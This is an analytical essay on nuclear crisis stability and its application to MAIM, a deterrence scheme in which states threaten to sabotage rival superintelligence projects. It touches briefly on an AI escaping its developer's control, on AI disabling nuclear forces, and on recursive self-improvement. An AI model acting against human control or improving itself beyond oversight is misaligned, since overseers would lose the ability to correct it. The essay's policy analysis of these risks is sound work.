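# Crisis stability, first-strike stability and mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM)

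## Why a state in a nuclear crisis might strike first

Crisis stability is the degree to which states in a confrontation lack reasons to attack first. Those reasons include fear and misperception as well as military advantage, so a crisis can be unstable even when neither government wants a war. American strategists developed the idea in the late 1950s, when long-range bombers and the first ballistic missiles made it conceivable that a single surprise attack would destroy an opponent's nuclear forces on the ground. The idea has since been applied to AI. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers will deter one another from racing to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. Critics of this scheme, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), object that it would invite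 early attacks.

Strategic stability is the broader condition in which rivals have little incentive to start a war (crisis stability) or to build up arms against each other (arms-race stability). First-strike stability is narrower and depends only on whether the two sides' forces and vulnerabilities reward striking first, regardless of what their leaders feel or misread. Officials often use these terms more loosely. A chapter from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) criticizes the Russian government for using "strategic stability" like "diplomatic spackling paste", but accepts that some Russian worries fit the strict meaning. For example, missile defenses could make Russia's nuclear forces less survivable, which would directly affect incentives to use nuclear weapons first.

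A state strikes preemptively when it believes an enemy is about to attack. It thinks war is coming anyway and wants to strike first. A preventive strike aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent. The state gives up peace now because it expects to be worse off later if it waits. Most of the classic writing on crisis stability is about preemption.

### Weapons that survive an attack

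In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter argued that a state deters attack with the force it can still deliver after an enemy has hit it. Strategists now call this a second-strike capability, and a country can own many weapons without having one. Wohlstetter was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force. He thought most Western commentators were badly wrong to believe that the hydrogen bomb had more or less abolished general war because both sides had it and neither would dare begin. A 1956 RAND study had already warned that the American strike force presented "soft, relatively few, relatively undefended targets".

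The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even with ten thousand missiles, the Soviet Union would be insane to attack an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would be delivered. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, each in a shelter that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, the chance of one surviving the attack aimed at it would be around one in a million.

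Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force, and surviving the enemy's attack was only one of them. The force also has to operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents. After an attack, someone has to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The bombers or missiles then need the range to reach enemy territory, a way past the air defenses, and enough power to destroy targets that may be protected by blast shelters. Measures that help with one hurdle tend to make another harder. Missile submarines, for example, hide well but are hard to reach with orders. Dispersing bombers over more bases helps a little, but a squadron with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and an enemy missile costing about sixteen million might eliminate it. Even allowing for misses, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one.

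Wohlstetter wrote that if each side can destroy the other's retaliatory forces by shooting first, the situation resembles a Western gun duel, in which waiting is risky. Weapons that cannot survive an attack may also make one more likely. The United States was then preparing to place Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, close to the Soviet Union. These missiles had little chance of surviving a Soviet surprise attack, so they added little to the American ability to retaliate, but they were well placed for a first strike. A Soviet planner could reasonably conclude that the United States meant to strike first.

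Wohlstetter overestimated the Soviet arsenal of those years (the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles in place by 1961), but his argument does not depend on that forecast. He argued that the danger comes from vulnerable forces, and that a government with more weapons than its rival can still be vulnerable.

### How much fear is enough

Vulnerable forces explain how a state might gain by striking first, but not why it would strike if both governments prefer peace to even a successful surprise attack. The economist Thomas Schelling addressed this question in a RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the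 householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so. Each then has a motive to shoot in self-defense, even though the other's only motive for shooting is also self-defense.

A small game shows how much fear it takes. Two states each choose to wait or to strike, and one state's payoffs are these:

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | R | S |
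| **State strikes** | F | B |

R is the value of continued peace, F the value of striking a rival that waits, S the value of waiting while the rival strikes, and B the value of striking when the rival strikes too. Assume that peace beats a successful first strike (R > F), and that striking beats sitting still under attack (B > S). Let p be the probability, in this state's judgment, that the rival will attack. Waiting is then worth (1 − p)R + pS, and striking is worth (1 − p)F + pB. Striking is the better choice when p(B − S) exceeds (1 − p)(R − F), which rearranges to

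p > p* = (R − F) / ((R − F) + (B − S)).

R − F is what the state loses if it strikes a rival that was not going to attack, and B − S is the loss it avoids by striking when the rival is going to attack. Schelling states the same condition as odds, comparing the loss from attacking in error with the loss from wrongly failing to attack.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that R = 0, F = −20, S = −100 and B = −80. R − F and B − S are both 20, so p* = 0.5, and the state should strike only if it thinks an attack more likely than not. Now suppose both sides' forces become easier to destroy. A first strike removes more of the rival's retaliation, so F rises to −10. Launching under attack also does more good relative to waiting, so B rises to −60. The threshold falls to 10 / (10 + 40), or 0.2. A government that puts the chance of attack at 30 percent would have waited before the change, because waiting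 was worth −30 and striking −38. After the change, waiting is still worth −30 but striking is worth −25, so the government attacks, even though its estimate of the chance of attack and the value it places on peace are the same as before.

The B − S term represents use-it-or-lose-it pressure, the incentive to use a capability now because it may soon be destroyed or stop working. This pressure on one side also endangers the other. In a passage quoted by the Hudson Institute, Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, wrote that American vulnerability would "both tempt" the Soviets to start a war and "compel" them to. They would be tempted because the attack might succeed, and compelled because they could see that Americans with exposed bombers had a reason to strike early. If striking first spares a state nothing when the rival attacks, B equals S and the threshold rises to 1, so nothing short of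 certainty that the rival will attack justifies a first strike.

Unlike a preemptive attacker, a preventive attacker places a lower value on waiting even if its rival plans no attack, because it expects to be weaker later. If R falls to −30 while F stays at −20, striking is the better choice even at p = 0. Reassurance that the rival plans no attack can ease preemptive fear, but it doesn't remove a government's preventive reason to strike.

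### When fear feeds on itself

Schelling found that small fears of attack do not build on each other until both sides strike, provided the players are calculating and know the risks. Players choose to attack only if at least one of them has sufficient reason to do so at the outset. In his model, each player has a fixed, known probability of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality or by mistake. The payoffs are 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for its victim and 0 for simultaneous attack, so a player does better to attack if the other's probability of attacking is above 50 percent. If that probability is 20 percent on each side, both players do best to wait, and each side's chance of attacking stays at 20 percent. If it is 80 percent on each side, both attack. If it is 80 percent for one and 20 percent for the other, the steadier player attacks in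 self-defense, and the erratic one, foreseeing this, attacks as well.

Each side's fear again increases the other's once the players are nervous or have to rely on imperfect warning. If fear makes the householder more likely to shoot, and the burglar can see that fear, each man's nervousness adds to the other's. Schelling's other case doesn't require nervousness. A warning system can miss a real attack or mistake a flock of seagulls for one, and for a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that grows more worried about a surprise attack will rationally demand less evidence before it launches, which makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm. Its rival notices the higher risk and normally lowers its own standard of evidence in response, so both sides end up in more danger even though each adjusted rationally.

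A state may therefore benefit from paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or from visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack. Schelling even suggested that the US Navy, while searching hard for ways to detect missile submarines, should hope that the problem could not be solved, because a Soviet Union with a secure deterrent would have less reason to strike first.

Wohlstetter saw the same difficulty in operating nuclear forces, since greater alertness protects a force against surprise but raises the risk of an unintended war. For bombers, the Air Force used a procedure then known as "fail-safe," in which the aircraft take off on a serious but ambiguous warning and turn back unless they receive a specific order to continue. A launched missile cannot be reliably recalled, so its owner must wait for much clearer evidence of an attack before launching it, but has little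 time to do so if the missile is vulnerable on the ground.

### Measuring the incentive

In the 1980s RAND analysts tried to quantify the structural part of the problem. In *First-Strike Stability* (1989), Glenn Kent and David Thaler defined first-strike stability as the condition in which neither superpower perceives that the force posture motivates the other to launch the first nuclear strike in a crisis. The definition depends on what each side thinks the other's incentives are, which restates Schelling's point in terms of force planning.

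Their index compares two costs for each side: the cost of going first, and the cost of going second after absorbing the opponent's strike. A side's cost takes in both the damage it suffers and the damage it fails to inflict. Dividing the first-strike cost by the second-strike cost gives a ratio for each side, and the index is the product of the two ratios:

index = (cost of going first ÷ cost of going second) for the United States × (the same ratio) for the Soviet Union.

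An index near 1 means that striking first saves almost nothing, and the advantage of striking first grows as the index falls toward 0. If the illustrative payoffs above stand in for costs, the sturdier forces score (20/100)², or 0.04, and the more vulnerable ones score (10/100)², or 0.01. The index leaves out both p, the belief about whether an attack is coming, and how much either government values peace, so it can rank force postures but cannot give the probability of war.

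Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) judged in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* that the superpowers' postures showed no undue instability, but that simply cutting the number of weapons could make matters worse, because the type and basing of forces matter more than the totals. Three decades earlier, Schelling had worked through an example in which a larger force is harder to disarm, even in proportion to its size. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. An attacker needs a little over 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 to fewer than 100, more than 800 if the force has 400, and more than 2,400 if it has 800.

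Missile defenses can also increase the incentive to strike first. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that first-strike stability was robust at the time, but that nationwide defenses competing with the other side's offensive forces would generally erode it. A defense that would let many missiles through in a full first strike may cope with the weakened retaliation of a force that has already lost most of its missiles. The defended state therefore has more to gain by striking first, which makes waiting more dangerous for its opponent.

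These measures capture little of how leaders reason. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, tried to bring that reasoning into the analysis, and later RAND work moved further from the index. Morgan (2013), in *Crisis Stability and Long-Range Strike*, asked which American strike systems (fighters, bombers or missiles) would best help calm a confrontation. On Morgan's account, a government in a crisis has to limit its own vulnerability to surprise attack, which is the structural question of first-strike stability. It also has to deter without implying that an attack is imminent, which depends on the other side's perceptions and is part of the wider idea of crisis stability.

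Morgan's study judges systems qualitatively against a set of attributes, rather than by solving a game or computing an index. DefenceTalk summarizes the attributes as potency, the ability to minimize American vulnerability to surprise, flexibility, responsiveness, and the ability to convey the intended message. A system can do well on one and badly on another. Ballistic missiles are potent and fast, but nobody can recall them after launch, and it is hard to send a graded signal with a weapon that is either in its silo or in flight. Fighters can move visibly and return home, but their shorter range ties them to bases near the adversary. Wohlstetter estimated that the Soviets could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield against bases that close as they could at intercontinental range.

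Bombers avoid much of this because they can signal from a distance and turn around. CSBA's *The Case for Long Range Strike* (2008), a think-tank report advocating a new bomber, argues that bombers are better than ballistic missiles for nuclear threats against regional powers because they give a president "more time for second thoughts". The point is fair, but it holds only while the bombers are safe. When they are parked on a few known airfields, they are the vulnerable targets described in the 1956 study.

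### The option of backing down

The two-by-two game has a serious gap because it lets a frightened state only strike or wait, while real governments in a crisis can also give way. The political scientist Robert Powell made this option central to *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), a formal re-examination of the subject. Powell accepts the traditional logic up to a point: even if a first strike cannot save a state from terrible retaliation, preemption may look like the least of evils once war seems likely enough. But he then studies games in which there is an advantage to striking first and the crisis is still completely stable. Four general conditions guarantee this stability, so a crisis can be unstable only if at least one of them fails.

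The illustrative game shows why if we add a third choice, backing down, with a payoff of −5. This is a painful concession, but a small one compared with nuclear war. A first strike yields at best −20 with the sturdier forces and −10 with the vulnerable ones. If backing down reliably ends the danger, it is therefore better than striking first, whatever the state believes about its rival, and the threshold p* no longer matters. If the rival knows that the state would rather back down, it has less reason to worry about a first strike made out of fear.

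The choice then depends on whether conceding would end the danger. Suppose a government puts the chance of attack at 70 percent if it stands firm, and thinks some chance q of attack would remain even if it conceded. Conceding is then worth −5 − 95q. With the sturdier forces, striking is worth −62, so conceding is better as long as q is below 0.6. With the vulnerable forces, striking is worth −45, and the limit falls to about 0.42. Vulnerability can therefore still make striking the better choice, but only for a government that doubts conceding would make it safe.

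Whether a state strikes first also depends on how much it would lose by conceding. Wohlstetter listed circumstances in which Soviet leaders might find a surprise attack the smaller risk: a disastrous defeat in a peripheral war, revolt spreading from the satellite states into Russia itself, or fear of an American attack. In the first two, conceding might end the losing government's rule, and it could be desperate enough to strike even if it did not believe an attack was imminent.

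## How MAIM works and what kind of strike it threatens

MAIM also starts from a government that expects ruin if it does nothing. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it. A rival that kept control might develop weapons that nobody else could resist, perhaps including a way to disarm its opponents' nuclear forces. If the rival lost control, the AI would endanger everyone, including the rival's allies. The three authors therefore expect a state to disable such a project rather than wait to see how it turns out.

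Promises of good behavior would do little to calm this state. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the policy researcher Oscar Delaney explains that international pressure normally makes governments keep their word, but it no longer works on a country with an unrivaled lead.

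The danger depends more on the gap between the two sides' AI capabilities than on the level of either side's. Delaney notes that China would probably remain a great power if its systems stayed nearly as good as America's. The main worry is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed that makes the same case for a general audience, warns that the first country to automate research could gain an expanding lead in both offense and defense. A head start of a few months might then become overwhelming.

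The proposal arranges a state's options for interfering into an escalation ladder that starts with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage of AI training, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centers or their power supply. At the top are wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, argues that escalating step by step gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures were enough.

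Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM is already the default, because great powers can spy on and cripple each other's AI projects today and have good reason to do so. They also think governments should work to make this situation more stable. According to Delaney, the first claim holds for the United States and China only if China expects a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, China is willing to attack to prevent that, and the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war.

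The stabilizing measures are part of the second claim. Governments would explain the escalation ladder in advance, so that a rival does not mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. They would build data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one kills fewer people. Transparency and inspections would let them check on a rival's projects without relying only on spies. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states will accept inspections without a strong reason, but hope the threat of sabotage will give them one.

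### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike, but the two arrangements are structured differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A nuclear attack | A rival's bid for AI dominance |
| **Timing of the response** | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
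| **Target of the response** | The attacker's forces and society | The AI project, and wider targets if that fails |
| **What should discourage the rival** | It cannot escape retaliation | It cannot protect its project from sabotage |

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM cannot rely on any of the features that make nuclear retaliation all but certain. They write that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, and that the victim can see it coming, knows who launched it, and can be very confident of having enough weapons left to retaliate.

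In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay for RAND, Michael Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD. Guaranteed retaliation kept the peace in the Cold War by making a first strike futile, whereas MAIM would make striking first a standing policy. Mazarr would rather have the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and make their AI industries and societies hard to cripple. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on what kept the Cold War rivalry stable and recommends a more resilient AI industry.

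Mazarr is right about the inversion, but it is less clear that a secure AI project would calm a rival as a secure missile force does. Schelling could hope that Soviet submarines would stay hidden because a hidden submarine protects its own side's ability to retaliate and does little to remove the other side's. A superintelligence project might remove a rival's ability to retaliate, and then protecting the project from attack would give the rival more to fear. Mazarr doubts that it would, because he thinks superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, so no single moment will give one country complete dominance. The case for resilience depends heavily on that forecast.

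Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD but deny that this counts against their proposal. They write that MAIM is preemptive by design, comparable to American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. States disrupt a project when they see it as an imminent threat, so their means of sabotage do not have to survive an earlier attack. The victim also does not need to know who was responsible, because the prospect of sabotage can discourage a racing state even if the saboteur remains anonymous.

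The point about retaliation seems correct, but the point about attribution is only partly correct, because the escalation ladder is also meant to signal to rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja say that where talks have failed, early escalations can show a rival that it has crossed a line. A developer learns very little about where that line is if it cannot tell sabotage from an ordinary fault, or does not know which government is behind the sabotage. Anonymity also protects the saboteur from reprisals, which makes attacking more tempting.

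### Why most maiming attacks would be preventive

Hendrycks and Khoja use the word "preemption", while the term in the original paper, in a passage that Mazarr quotes, is "preventive sabotage". The original term fits the strict definitions better. A government that sabotages a training run is usually trying to stop a rival from becoming too strong to resist, and the rival may not have decided what to do with that strength. The Iranian comparison is similar in this respect, since the American efforts targeted a weapon that Iran did not yet have.

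Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states would see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. But the proposal's main redline, intelligence recursion, comes earlier, and they cite projections that a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. A strike at that redline would be preemptive only if the state launching it believed its rival was about to attack.

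*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) accordingly studies such attacks as a form of preventive war. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also uses the term in his policy advice in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He writes that if China takes a surprise lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, Washington should consider military strikes on the data centers involved, including preventive ones.

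Fear of being attacked does much less to encourage a maiming attack than it does to encourage a nuclear first strike. In the nuclear game, a state should strike once it thinks the probability of being attacked exceeds the threshold p*. The same game can model maiming attacks, with the payoffs for peace (R = 0), striking a rival that waits (F = −20) and waiting while attacked (S = −100) unchanged. Wrecking a data center leaves its owner's missiles and cyber forces intact, so a state that expects those forces to hit it gains almost nothing by maiming first. Its payoff when both sides strike, B, might therefore be −98. The threshold is then 20 / (20 + 2), or about 0.91, compared with 0.5 for the sturdier nuclear forces and 0.2 for the vulnerable ones.

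The game so far leaves out the preventive motive, which is the cost of waiting. A simple condition captures it, offered here as an illustration and not drawn from the MAIM literature. Suppose the state expects no attack at all. Let q be the chance that the rival wins dominance if left alone, L the loss to the state if that happens, e the share of the danger that a strike removes, and C the cost of striking, reprisals included. Waiting costs q×L on average. Striking costs C plus the danger that remains, (1 − e)×q×L. A strike therefore pays if

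e × q × L > C.

Suppose q = 0.3, L = 100 and C = 20. A strike that removes 90 percent of the danger (e = 0.9) is worth 27, more than C, so the state is better off attacking. If the strike removes only half the danger (e = 0.5), it is worth 15, and the state is better off waiting. The break-even value of e is about 0.67.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts even superintelligence could overcome all the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If Fearon is right, both q and L are smaller than MAIM's proponents suppose. q is also lower for a laggard that can steal the leader's models, because the leader's advantage would not last.

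Abecassis argues that sabotage would probably only delay an AI project, because developers can return to an earlier saved version and the hardware is too widely distributed to attack all of it easily. But since the danger comes from the gap between rival countries, a delay may remove much of that danger. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in early 2025, and a six-month delay to the American projects could have closed that gap. A delay would do much less if the United States responded by sabotaging China's projects, because both countries would slow down and the gap would stay roughly the same.

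A rival's promise not to attack does nothing to lower q. For that, the worried government needs evidence about the AI project itself.

### When fear of attack returns

Schelling's mechanism applies again if the AI project is itself a weapon or will soon become one. Jim Mitre of RAND warned the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might make possible a "splendid first cyber strike" that completely disables the victim's ability to retaliate in kind (Washington Times, 2025). Disabling the computers that run such a system could prevent or weaken the attack. If that raises B from −98 to −60, p* falls from 0.91 to about 0.33.

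Nuclear forces could face a similar problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe how AI might help find an enemy's nuclear weapons, and how autonomous weapons could quickly knock out those weapons or the systems that command them. They expect nuclear powers facing this threat to move toward hair-trigger alert and to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Fearon's doubts would be some comfort only if leaders shared them, because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

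Superintelligence might also take away a rival's ability to carry out a maiming attack. Mazarr argues that a country that reached superintelligence before its rivals hit it could block their attacks, which would give it a veto over their whole MAIM strategy. The rivals would know that their threat would eventually stop working, but not when. This would put them under use-it-or-lose-it pressure to strike early, even if they expected no attack themselves.

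A state's cyber access to a rival's AI systems can expire much sooner, because the rival may find the intrusion or repair the flaw that allowed it. Suppose that q is 0.3 because the rival's project is equally likely to be harmless (q = 0) or very dangerous (q = 0.6). The state will learn which next month, and nothing irreversible will happen before then. Striking now with e = 0.9 gives an expected loss of 23. If the access will still work next month, waiting reduces the expected loss to 13, because there is an even chance that the state won't need to strike. If the access is about to disappear and later attacks would have e = 0.5, waiting raises the expected loss to 25. The state should then strike now, before it knows whether the project is dangerous.

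That calculation includes no fear of the other side's intentions beyond q. Fear grows when the leading country reacts to the threat. A leader that expects sabotage has a reason to finish its project before the attack comes, even if it had planned to go slowly. Its rival sees the project speed up and raises its estimate of q. With e = 0.9, a rise in q from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the value of a strike from 18 to 27, which is above the cost of 20. The leader can foresee this, which gives it even more reason to hurry. This is close to the situation of Schelling's householder and burglar, except that one side responds to its fear by speeding up an AI project instead of by shooting.

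The spiral isn't inevitable. The leader may be unable to go much faster, and a hurried project may be less secure and so easier to sabotage. The leader can also back down, as Powell's frightened states could. Its choice would depend on how seriously it takes the threat and what it would lose by backing down.

### Would the threat deter a racing state?

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (March 2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that it would not. Mazarr's later essay restates their doubts about credibility, arguing that without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI work is much more exposed than this suggests. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to move underground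 easily, it depends on fragile supply chains, and most companies' security is lax. An attacker concerned about a recursion would not need to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but it would need to stop the work from moving to data centers it had not attacked.

A state that is able to attack may still be unwilling to. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, in which the United States warned that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja point to similar American warnings as evidence that a threat can deter without a precise redline. But this example also works against them, because if vague warnings of nuclear retaliation have kept rivals from attacking the American power grid, they may also keep rivals from attacking American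 data centers.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if it could see that an intelligence explosion was under way. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the stakes, and note that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

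The ladder is meant to answer some of these doubts. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, so American leaders might dismiss a threat as a bluff. Starting with small attacks and working upward could convince them without going straight from words to missiles. But the small attacks are the least likely to stop a determined country. With q×L still at 30, a covert cyber operation that removes 30 percent of the danger has a benefit of 9, so it is worth doing if its downside is 5. A missile strike that removes 90 percent has a benefit of 27, which doesn't justify expected reprisals of 60. With numbers like these, a country can credibly threaten low-level sabotage but not the missile strike that would be more likely to stop its rival.

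The other objection is that the threat of sabotage may be too weak to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a country that halts its own AI program loses about as much as one whose program a rival destroys. If so, racing can't leave it much worse off than stopping, and even a one-in-ten chance of succeeding would make the attempt worthwhile. Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm beyond the project. Sabotage would probably only delay a project, so Abecassis thinks denial is too weak to deter a state that could gain world dominance. MAIM would then have to rely on punishment, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI, and this carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

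Abecassis allows that risk-averse leaders might still hold back if they were nearly certain to lose a huge investment. Hendrycks and Khoja instead argue that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Protecting a project from sabotage takes money and effort away from research. A state that keeps hardening its project and refuses to negotiate also reveals its intentions, so its rivals can plan accordingly. On this argument, MAIM can slow a race, but it loses some of its promise as a deterrent. If the racing state keeps going, its rivals have to carry out their threats and move up the escalation ladder, and the risk of war rises at each step.

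A better reply is to tie the threat to especially dangerous methods such as recursion. A country could then give up fully automated AI research and keep its data centers, its ordinary AI industry and its slower research, all of which it might lose in an attack. It would lose less by stopping than by being attacked, contrary to what Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr assume. It would lose even less if its rival also stopped, and Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

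## Whether a state could know when to strike, and whether it could afford to wait

A threat against recursion deters only if both governments can tell whether a recursion is under way. A country that has given up fully automated research must be able to show that it has, or its rival may attack anyway. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubted that either side would know, and feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In a passage that Mazarr quotes in the later essay, they expected each country to scrutinize the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia", with a great risk of misperception.

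States have no agreed sign of danger to look for in AI, whereas the operators of Schelling's imperfect warning system knew they were looking for missiles. Mazarr also sees no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack.

### What a rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold examines the difficulty of monitoring a rival's AI progress in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers. Governments can track chips, data centers and computing power. But progress also comes from better algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient use of data, and satellite images reveal little about these. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than its American competitors. The release surprised many American developers and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

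A government can therefore sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, concludes that it is racing ahead, and starts sabotaging what is actually a nationwide cloud computing service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new architecture and China reaches superintelligence first. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, so a state watching the United States also has many places to monitor. Arnold thinks China still has the easier task because security at those laboratories is lax, although Chinese companies reduce this advantage by publishing their models.

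Either government, if it fears sabotage, also has a reason to pretend to be further behind than it is, so its rival will discount even genuine signs of weakness. Spying adds to the suspicion, because a state that breaks into a laboratory's network to monitor its progress could also steal its research, and the victim cannot easily tell which the state intends.

Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack once superintelligence seems close, and so decides to attack first. This explains maiming attacks less convincingly, because they usually leave the rival's missiles and hackers able to hit back.

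Even without such a spiral, the preventive motive can produce false alarms. A strike is worthwhile if the danger it removes, e × q × L, is greater than its cost, C. Assume that L is still 100, C is 20 and e is 0.9, and that the rival's project is either harmless (q = 0) or very dangerous (q = 0.6). Striking a dangerous project is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 100, or 54, before costs. A government that has to decide immediately should therefore strike if it thinks the chance that the project is dangerous is above 20/54, or about 37 percent, which means it could rationally attack a project that it thinks is probably harmless.

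### Whether MAIM causes the danger

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states into early or mistaken escalation. They add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. But they attribute these dangers to the race for superintelligence and say that MAIM's talks, inspections and gradual escalation would reduce them.

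They are right that a government that expects a rival's project to ruin it has a reason to strike, with or without a doctrine. But the doctrine could bring the danger sooner. Mazarr observes that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to expect ruin from the other's project so far. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model.

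Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence and cyber agencies already spy on rival AI projects and prepare to disrupt them. That is probably true, but a declared policy of sabotage goes further, because a government that has publicly promised to act may feel obliged to do so on evidence it would otherwise have let pass. MAIM's stabilizing measures have to outweigh this risk, and several of them depend on each side being able to see what the other is doing.

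### How fast a recursion would be, and how near it is

A redline is a development that a state says or implies would trigger its attack. Abecassis objects that recursion is about as late a redline as a state could choose. Letting AI systems write software on their own is acceptable, but the same systems might soon afterwards produce a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. If the recursion between those two points is fast, a rival may not identify it and respond in time. A developer can also approach the redline in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack.

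Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the months or years they expect a recursion to take would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. Months would be enough for a cyberattack that a state had already prepared. But a rival can use only the time left after it notices the recursion. If the recursion takes six months and the rival's spies need four to recognize it, two months remain. Gradual escalation also takes time, because a state has to wait and see what the target does next before it knows whether a mild attack worked. A government with little time left would be tempted to start with a heavier attack.

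METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence of how near the redline is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic, a leading American AI company, was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks.

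To double overall progress, researchers must get much more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a model's capabilities depend on both training compute and methods. If compute is not growing any faster, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If labor and computing power matter about equally, AI has to make the labor four to nine times as productive, and since new ideas get harder to find, Cotra puts the current figure at very roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

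What METR found at Anthropic is still AI-assisted research, which Hendrycks and Khoja explicitly distinguish from recursion, so it does not cross their redline. That redline may not be far away, though. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. A bottleneck could make the extrapolation fail, but METR found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

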